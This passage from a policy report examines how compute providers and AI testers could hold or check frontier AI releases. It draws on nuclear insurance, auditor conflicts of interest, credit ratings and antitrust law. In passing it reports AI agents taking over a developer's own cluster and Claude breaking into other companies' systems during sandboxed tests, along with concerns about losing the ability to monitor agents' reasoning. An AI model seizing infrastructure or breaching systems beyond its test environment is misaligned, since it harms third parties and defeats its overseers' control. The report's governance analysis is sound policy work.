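Nuclear operators have to pay for one another's accidents. In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act capped the liability of American plant owners to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out who would pay the public's claims under the July 2025 figures:

1. Private insurers would cover the first $500 million at each site.
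2. If the claims were higher, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool would share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the charge is the same for every large reactor, so a careful operator would pay as much per reactor as the one that had the accident.
3. If a court found that even this might not be enough, the owners could each have to add up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
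4. Congress would then decide whether more relief was needed.

Owners must also carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to pay for stabilising and cleaning up their own site after an accident. The regulator added this rule after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because it feared owners might be unable to pay for the work. Only one insurer provides the cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders.

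The nuclear industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry polices itself by peer review, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and the public regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout reports that researchers who studied INPO found it very effective.

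The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, wrote that the nuclear industry set up INPO out of self-interest. A meltdown at a badly run plant could hurt even the operator of an excellent plant far away. The commission saw the same incentive in the oil industry, whose reputation could "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

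The insurers' estimates are the best evidence that having money at stake can improve judgement. A 1981 study that Trout describes inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. In a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean one accident every four years, and the report's rate would mean one every 200 years. A 1992 study of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate had been more accurate.

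Insurers had good reason to estimate accurately how often reactors fail, since a mistake would cost them money. But deciding how often the public should tolerate a failure is a different task. The insurers' policies capped their payouts, so an accident that did $50 billion of harm would have cost them no more than one that just reached the cap.

The public's losses count for more in nuclear power than in the other two industries. Insurers paid out about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, including lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. But the whole arrangement covers only a little over $16 billion, so if a reactor accident did as much harm as run A might, about $34 billion would be left for Congress to consider or for the victims to bear. Congress set that limit and a public regulator licenses the plants, so operators did not decide for themselves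 how much danger their neighbours should accept.

Peer review's contribution to the industry's safety record is hard to isolate because the regulator and the insurers were inspecting the same plants. INPO's methods may also work less well in other industries. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* supported the idea of a similar body for oil companies but said that joint action by their executives would raise more antitrust concerns than it does among regulated utilities. Oil companies would also worry about exposing proprietary information, as AI developers already do. INPO's members run the reactors themselves, so they resemble AI developers more than the cloud companies or testers that serve those developers.

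### Where a provider's exposure counts

A compute provider has the strongest incentive to prevent damage to its own machines. If a customer's agents took over a cluster, as OpenAI's agents took over one of OpenAI's own in July 2026, the provider would lose working time, have to rebuild systems and perhaps lose customers. It would notice most of this harm quickly and pay for much of it. Its exposure is a good reason to let it decide who gets administrator rights, how to separate customers and when to stop a job that is attacking its network. It might be too cautious, as in run B, but the developer can then offer a higher fee or an indemnity.

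Other customers whose data sits on the same machines also get some protection, because they can switch providers. In Trout's analysis, market pressure adds to the effect of liability when a product harms the people who buy it. People who aren't customers can't exert that pressure.

Strangers benefit mainly when the failure that hurts them would also hurt the provider, as with the warehouse fire. A network that keeps agents away from a cloud company's control systems may also keep them away from Hugging Face. But in Irregular's tests, the reported damage was to other companies, not to Irregular's own systems. A provider that worried only about its own machines might guard them carefully and still leave an internet connection open.

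Testing providers mostly risk their reputations, which suffer only when people find out about a failure. If Anthropic had not searched its logs, Claude's break-ins might not have harmed Irregular, because the first victims Anthropic reached had not noticed them. The possible loss is also limited, since a firm cannot lose more business than it has.

Bearing risk does the least to align a provider with the public interest on the catastrophes that matter most in a safety objective. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the cloud company's chips would keep working normally, and the company might not know what the customer had asked. It could face lawsuits and public anger later, but it could not pay for thousands of deaths, and a court might hold only the developer responsible. A provider's potential losses therefore give little reason to expect it to choose a better threshold for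 such a model than the developer would.

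## Whether providers can be independent of the developers they serve

A provider may earn fees from a developer, own some of its shares or sell a competing product. Any of these could affect the provider's judgement about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Four kinds of ties to a developer matter most for a provider's independence. A provider that the developer pays has a reason to keep the developer happy. A provider that the developer selects can have the same reason even if it is unpaid, because the developer can choose another provider next time. A provider that owns shares in the developer loses money when the developer loses value. A provider that competes with the developer has the opposite incentive, because it gains when the developer is delayed.

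### Cloud and chip companies

The largest compute providers have several of these ties at once. According to OpenAI, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of it when the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, though later funding rounds will have changed that figure. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google is also a shareholder. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity from Microsoft. All four investors also build their own AI models.

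Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so it would lose $2.7 billion on paper if a pause cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion. It would also lose whatever OpenAI stopped spending on Azure. It might recover some of these losses if OpenAI's customers switched to Microsoft's own models. There is no reason to expect these interests to cancel out, and an outsider could not easily tell which was stronger.

Specialised data-centre operators compete less with developers, but they also have financial ties. In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to take $350 million of CoreWeave's shares as part of a computing contract, which made OpenAI a part-owner of its supplier. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips.

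### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, which may become a tester. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, report claims* described the deal before either side had confirmed it. Nvidia confirmed it on 3 September 2026, according to The Next Web. Six weeks later, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face about outside evaluation.

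If the purchase under discussion goes through, an Nvidia subsidiary will assess Anthropic's safety. Nvidia has agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it has a reason to want a mild verdict. But it has also committed tens of billions of dollars to its own open models, which outsiders can download and run. Tom's Hardware explains that Nvidia wants open models to stay competitive with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models may come to run best on other companies' chips. A harsh verdict on Claude could help open models compete.

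Hugging Face has a commercial reason to be fair. In ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*, the analyst Charlie Dai says that its value lies in its neutrality and that Nvidia has strong incentives to keep it open to every vendor. But he was talking about a platform for sharing models. Developers would soon notice favouritism there, whereas a slight bias in a safety assessment would be much harder to spot.

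### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture gives the same amount but describes its purpose more broadly as AI safety. Neither statement discloses a fee, and neither supports the claim in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over that period.

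Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to fund the work directly because it was important and urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Even if the whole $1 billion were a fee, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture probably has more to lose from its other business with Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes a partnership under which Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude. The two companies also agreed to invest together in a Claude centre inside Accenture that designs products for its clients. A finding that Claude was unsafe would be awkward for those consultants. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)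 points out that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

Accenture and Anthropic also compete. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and several investment firms had launched a venture to install Claude in mid-sized businesses, which put Anthropic in direct competition with the largest consulting firms. Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI, and the evaluation deal is non-exclusive. These wider interests make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but not a disinterested judge of Claude.

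### Testers without a fee

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

However, METR gets access to unreleased models and does not have to pay for all the computing power it uses. It has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy.

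The American Conservative makes a more pointed criticism, saying that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. She is the sister of Anthropic's chief executive. These ties are a good reason for METR to disclose its donors, but the magazine gives no example of a finding they influenced. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 would be surprising from a tester beholden to Anthropic, though it cannot prove that METR has never softened another review.

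There is better evidence that METR's dependence on access affects its work. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry influenced their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted the report on the Hugging Face breach, according to The Indian Express. They stood by their findings, but their admission shows that the hope of future access can affect a report even when the tester has taken no fee.

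Testers who want access may have to accept poor terms. NPR reports that the non-profit SecureBio agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent assessment often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

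Equity ties can complicate an assessor's independence, as they do for Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the firm in the summer of 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, the price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

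Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is probably too small to matter much. The possible sale to OpenAI is a bigger concern, since Goodfire's owners might hope for another offer. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought it could be worth more as an independent company selling to several developers, but relying on those sales also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The conflict of interest is less serious than it would be for an auditor, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

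### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three say OpenAI's stated reasons were pretexts.

Korbak was OpenAI's contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

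Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

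OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement to NPR, which KJZZ carried, it added that they had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

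The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and keep employment matters private, but outsiders cannot check its account without the details. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the researchers about the further breach of trust it mentioned.

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so their worst fear did not come true. But the dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI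 said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

It is hard to measure how much such ties distort AI assessments, because there is rarely a second, independent result to compare an assessment with. Economists have made this comparison for pollution.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they conducted with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules. The other 240 kept the old system.

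The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than plants usually paid.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

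The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' readings vary), with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

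This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit, and that reform can benefit the public as well as improve the reports. The main limitation is that the researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they could not establish how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee or the back-checks.

### Ratings that borrowers pay for

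Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s bond issuers, who want high ratings, have mostly paid instead.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that while only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. The gap disappeared after S&P started charging issuers too. S&P's ratings rose most for bonds that were of lower quality or from which it could expect larger fees.

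Reputation can counteract this pressure. Covitz and Harrison (2003) studied about 2,000 credit rating changes and found that conflicts of interest had no important influence on them. A rating agency that regularly overrated bad companies would lose investors' trust, and its ratings would then be worth little to issuers.

This discipline failed badly for the complicated securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many debts and divide the income among investors. They found that a leading rating agency often gave its top rating, AAA, to a larger share of a CDO than its own main model justified. The CDOs with the largest adjustments beyond the model later suffered more severe downgrades.

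More credit rating agencies did not necessarily mean better ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, its established competitors gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. When issuers can shop around, a new competitor gives them another chance to find a generous rating.

### Few testers and few clients

As in the old system in Gujarat, AI developers usually choose their testers and sometimes pay them. Some AI test findings are also as hard for outsiders to judge as CDO ratings were. An investor in ordinary bonds eventually learns which companies defaulted, but nobody may ever learn whether an alignment assessment that found no problems was right, so testers have less reason to worry that mistakes will hurt their reputations.

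The small number of clients makes dependence worse. A testing firm with four clients of equal size loses a quarter of its income if it angers one and that client leaves, compared with 2.5% for a firm with 40.

Testers have some bargaining power with developers because there are so few of them. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and fewer still can study a frontier developer from the inside. Anthropic would struggle to replace METR with anyone as credible, which may help explain why it gave up its veto over METR's findings. But the shortage also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

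### Five remedies

Pooled funding would address testers' dependence on developers for payment. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that paid testers fixed fees, as the central fund in Gujarat did. The levy would have to be compulsory, or a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing. The fund's managers would need to be independent of developers. Even then, pooled funding would not have removed METR's worry about access, because METR was not taking OpenAI's money.

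Having a third party such as a regulator choose the tester would address the selection problem more directly, because testers could not win future work by being lenient. But testers specialise, and if only one were qualified, even random assignment would always select it. The developer would also have to give the assigned tester enough time and access. Otherwise, it could make an unwelcome assessment useless without refusing it.

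A licensing scheme is a weaker version of this. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license verification organisations because it fears that testers who rely on AI companies for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff", as its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC. Licensing can keep out incompetent testers, but if developers choose among the licensed ones, they can still pick the most lenient.

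Banning testers from owning equity in developers would be fairly simple. The ban would need to include parent companies, because otherwise it would not cover Nvidia's interests. It would also need to restrict sales to a developer for some time after an assessment. A ban would be much harder to apply to compute providers. Barring every shareholder in a developer from imposing a hold would exclude Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which have much of the leverage that makes a hold useful. A government could instead let them carry out a hold ordered by someone else.

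Rotating testers would stop any one of them from becoming too close to a developer, but each change would lose what the outgoing tester had learned about the developer's systems. Rotation also works poorly in a small market. Suppose six organisations can test for hacking risks, but three have commercial ties to the developer and another employs the developer's former staff. The remaining two could take turns, but each would know that the other would soon see its work, and both would want the developer to invite them back.

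Repeat checks would make it riskier to distort a finding. If inspectors recheck a fifth of all readings at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. An AI tester might write only one or two major conclusions a year, and at the same rate a single falsified conclusion would have only a 20% chance of being rechecked. Inspectors would have to recheck most of the important AI assessments to have a similar effect.

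A second team would also need something it could recheck. It could rerun a hacking test if the developer kept the same version of the model and the original settings, but it could not so easily repeat an interview with an engineer or a judgement about whether a safety argument was convincing. Repeat checks would work best for measurements, so the other remedies matter more for broad assessments such as METR's.

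### Setting a standard and judging by it

These conflicts would be worse if providers had the right to set safety objectives than if they only had the right to report, because nobody can back-check a choice about acceptable risk. In Gujarat, engineers could measure each chimney again and compare the result with a limit the auditors had not set. If the auditors had also controlled the limit, they could have measured every chimney honestly and raised the limit until their clients passed, and the back-checks would have found nothing wrong.

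Rating agencies already judge borrowers by standards they write themselves. Griffin and Tang found that before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs they studied met only the agency's default standard for AA, the grade below. Investors could compare the ratings with the agency's published criteria, but if the agency had quietly relaxed the criteria first, the same ratings would have looked consistent with them.

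A tester that wrote Anthropic's threshold for hacking and then decided whether Claude had crossed it would have two chances to favour Anthropic. It might also be slow to admit that the threshold was badly designed, since it would be criticising its own work.

A conflict of interest could also make the objectives too strict. If a commercial tester helped write a rule requiring each of five developers to buy four assessments a year at $2 million each, the rule would create a market worth $40 million a year, and the tester might be the obvious supplier. A cloud company with its own models could favour a threshold that its rival's next model would cross but its own would not. Both could give respectable safety reasons, and an outsider would struggle to prove that money had influenced them.

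However, a tester that votes on a threshold long before a release may face less pressure than one reporting on a finished model the week before its launch. If the threshold applies to every developer, a favour to one client also helps that client's rivals, and the other voters can overrule a tester whose proposal looks self-serving. This argument is stronger for an industry with hundreds of companies than for one with a handful, and a tester with access to unreleased models may already know whose model is about to cross the threshold.

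## Institutional designs for a provider role

How much say a provider has can depend on details such as how long a hold lasts and who pays if the hold was a mistake.

A testing firm is running a hacking test on a new model in an isolated network the firm built on a cloud company's machines. The developer wants the results before it releases the model at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. At 6 p.m. on Saturday, with 30 hours of testing left, one of the firm's engineers notices traffic leaving the network. It may be a harmless request to set a clock, or it may mean that the model can reach the internet. She needs 48 hours to find out, and the model should not be running while she investigates. If she pauses the test, it cannot finish before midnight on Tuesday, 15 hours after the planned release.

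The case is invented, though Irregular's environment failed in a similar way. The table sets out five designs that would each handle the case differently. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Supply contract | Joint board | Tester's hold | Standards council | Mutual body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sits** | Three experts named in the contract | Three people from the developer, two from its cloud company, two outsiders | The safety committee of the developer's board | Three developers, two compute providers, two testers, eight people from government and the public | Directors whom member companies elect |
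| **What it decides** | Whether the supplier may suspend a training run | Thresholds and releases | Whether a test resumes and a release goes ahead | Thresholds for every developer | Entry conditions, contributions and claims |
| **Trigger** | A model crosses a threshold in the contract without the agreed safeguards | A model reaches the level for review | The tester reasonably believes its test may harm outsiders | An annual review, or a request from five members | A member fails an inspection |
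| **Longest hold** | 14 days | 30 days | 72 hours, plus 14 days if a regulator agrees | None on a single model | Cover stops until the member fixes the fault |
| **Who hears appeals** | An arbitrator | The developer's board of directors | The regulator | A court | An arbitrator |
| **Who pays to run it** | The side that loses | Both companies | The developer | Developers, through a levy | Members |
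| **Who is liable** | The supplier for a hold in bad faith, the developer for harm | The developer, and perhaps the cloud company | The tester for a hold in bad faith, the developer for delay | A developer that breaks a threshold | The member at fault, then the pool |

Only the joint board has a close precedent in AI, the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up. The supply contract tightens terms that AI companies already use. The tester's hold is adapted from American securities law, the standards council from bodies that write product standards, and the mutual body from nuclear insurance.

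### Safety conditions in a supply contract

The contract in the table defines the danger, names the judges and limits how long the supplier can act before a ruling, unlike the right Musk publicly claimed over Colossus. It could use OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical. A supplier that thought a model had become Critical without matching safeguards could suspend the model's training run while the panel decided, but would have to leave everything else running, including safety tests.

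The contract would also have to give the panel the testers' results, because the cloud company cannot measure a model's hacking ability itself.

If a supplier suspends a developer's computing access while a panel reviews the case, someone has to pay for the idle chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost about $67 million for 14 days. If the developer owes that money whatever the panel decides, the supplier can delay a rival without losing any revenue. If the supplier must waive the fee when the panel rules against it, it will be more careful about suspending access, but it may also hesitate when it should act. A supplier that was 60% sure the panel would agree with it would face an expected loss of about $27 million, mostly to protect third parties.

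### When suppliers refuse together

A developer can escape one cloud company's condition by moving the run to another, so cloud companies might want to agree that none of them will host a run that doesn't meet the condition. That agreement could be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and weigh the effects of others before deciding. A developer harmed by an illegal boycott could sue for three times its losses.

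The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in 1961. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave its seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, a manufacturer, claimed that the tests were arbitrary, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court held that these claims, if true, described an illegal boycott. Cloud companies that refused chips to any model without a private tester's approval would run much the same antitrust risk, especially if the tester depended on funding from the developer's competitors.

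A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the society could not justify its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

Each cloud company can generally still refuse on its own, and several can refuse for the same reason as long as they have not agreed to do so. But a court may infer an agreement from emails, meetings and refusals that come suspiciously close together. A law or regulatory order requiring every supplier to refuse would be much safer, because the suppliers would not need to consult each other.

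Developers have a similar problem when they want to slow down together. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that antitrust fears are a central reason developers don't cooperate to reduce risks or allow enough time to vet new models. The article supports a bill that would protect some of this cooperation.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July. A press release on Capitol Releases describes a narrow safe harbour for AI companies that warn each other about threats and plan their defences together. They would have to act in good faith, and the protection would cover only certain defined risks to national security. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026)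 presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, including "distillation", a cheap way to copy a model by training another on its answers.

According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk (2026), the protection would be an affirmative defence, so someone could still sue the companies. The companies would then have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them, and price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal.

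A joint refusal to supply computing power would be hard to justify under this bill. Cloud companies would have to persuade a court that withholding chips from an American customer was a defensive measure against a national security risk. They would also have to show that security was their only purpose, which would be hard for Microsoft, Google and Amazon because they all build competing models. The bill has a companion in the House, but PolicyRisk lists no vote on the Senate version.

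### A joint board with a provider vote

On a board with three seats for the developer, two for the cloud provider and two for outsiders, a release needs four votes. The developer therefore has to persuade one outsider or one of the provider's members. The provider can block a release only if both outsiders vote with it, so how the outsiders are chosen matters more than the provider's seats. If the developer picks them, it will probably always find its fourth vote.

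The board also needs a rule for what happens if it has not decided after 30 days. If the model can then be released, the developer can get its way by handing over evidence slowly, but if the model stays on hold, the cloud company can block the release by not attending. The decision could instead go to the developer's directors, but that gives the developer the final say.

A vote could also make a provider easier to sue. A cloud company that had studied the test results and voted to release the model would be a more obvious defendant than one that had only rented out machines, because the minutes would record what it knew. The provider might ask the developer to indemnify it, but it would then have less financial reason to vote carefully. Some providers may prefer not to have the seat.

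The two companies may also compete. A cloud company that sees a customer's unreleased models and launch dates could use that information to plan its own products, so the board would need rules about who may take information back to which department. Such rules are hard to enforce when the same executives run both the company's cloud business and its AI research.

### A tester's hold right

Company auditors in the United States have a way to raise an alarm without having the power to fix the problem. Under a law of 1995, an auditor who finds a likely illegal act goes through the following steps:

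1. The auditor tells the company's management and makes sure that the audit committee of its board knows.
2. If the act is serious and management does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board.
3. The board has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
4. If the auditor does not receive proof that the board has done so, the auditor sends its own report to the SEC.

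Nobody can win a private suit against the auditor over what it says in that report.

Adding a tester's hold would let the tester stop a test or delay a release that depended on it. The safety committee of the developer's board would then have 72 hours to decide what to do. The tester could ask a regulator for up to 14 more days, but it could not start a second hold on the same facts. The tester would have no vote on whether the model was safe enough. The main gap is that no American agency has a clear duty to hear such a request for more time.

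The design works only if a tester can use it without taking on too much legal risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditing in good faith, provided the auditor follows established best practices. They also want victims of a careless audit to have someone to sue. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advised California that safe harbours for outside evaluators could help reveal information that developers do not disclose. A safe harbour could also protect a tester that places a hold in good faith. The tester would still be liable if it carelessly left the connection open and a third party's systems were harmed.

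### A standards council with minority seats

A standards council would set the thresholds for every developer but would not intervene in individual releases. The closest proposal in AI is Demis Hassabis's, though it reserves no seats specifically for compute or testing providers.

Older standards bodies have learned to worry about who votes. In 1980, members of an American fire-protection association voted on whether its electrical code should allow plastic tubing for wires. Steel-tubing companies had recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic tubing sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the company could not escape antitrust liability by treating the vote as political lobbying.

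Fixed seats prevent that trick. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, also has a guideline that no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a group writing a safety standard. In the table's version, compute providers and testers have four of the 15 seats. Developers and compute providers together have five, exactly a third. Counting them together is sensible because Google or Microsoft could sit as either. Even if the testers always sided with them, the three groups would have seven votes against eight.

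Four votes could still affect the outcome when the other members disagreed with each other. A tester could also explain why no available test could measure a proposed threshold, and the council would have to hear that explanation before voting.

### Regulatory markets

Some American states have looked at a different role for testing providers, in which the state approves private bodies and those bodies assess developers. Part of this approach comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while an industry that regulates itself does not answer to the public. Their alternative divides the work:

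1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for a licence.
3. Each company has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Competition gives private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The licence is supposed to stop them from attracting customers by being lax. A private regulator in this system has more power than a tester because it writes detailed rules that its customers must follow, but the government still sets the objective.

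The fourth step is hard to carry out for catastrophes. Suppose a government will tolerate one disaster a century among a regulator's customers, and a bad regulator's methods would lead to five. The bad regulator would have about a 61% chance of avoiding a disaster in its first ten years, compared with about 90% for a good one. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods or by near misses, which requires some of the expertise it was trying to get from them.

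### California's approved verifiers

The policy non-profit Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have let private organisations certify AI systems. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* says this might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits involving their certified models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a later version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and a stricter one for best practice.

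The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) has neither the commission nor the strong legal protection. By the start of 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must create a process for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs.

An IVO applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency assesses the applicant against published criteria. An approved IVO can therefore write the standards for its own assessments, but it cannot impose them on developers, because the law does not require them to hire an IVO. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify standards, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

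The agency must consult, "as appropriate", any of several listed groups, including AI auditors and IVOs. Testing providers therefore come close to the second rung, although the agency chooses whom to ask. Compute providers are not on the list. Google and Microsoft could take part as AI developers, but a company such as CoreWeave might have to persuade the agency that it was another "relevant stakeholder". The consultation is about how to judge verifiers, so it would not give any provider a say in how much risk a developer may take.

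An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity.

An audit gives a developer only modest legal protection. If a hospital sued over a cyberattack that the developer's AI model had helped carry out, an audit that met an identified standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could offer the audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the hospital could reply that the audit did not cover hacking.

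The governor signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, they must pay a fee and provide information, including the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. It has no rule for cases where there are none, so auditors will probably have to devise their own. At a hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal.

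AB 1405 is stricter about independence. An auditor cannot take a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. The auditor's report must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Accountants and accounting firms answer to their own licensing board instead.

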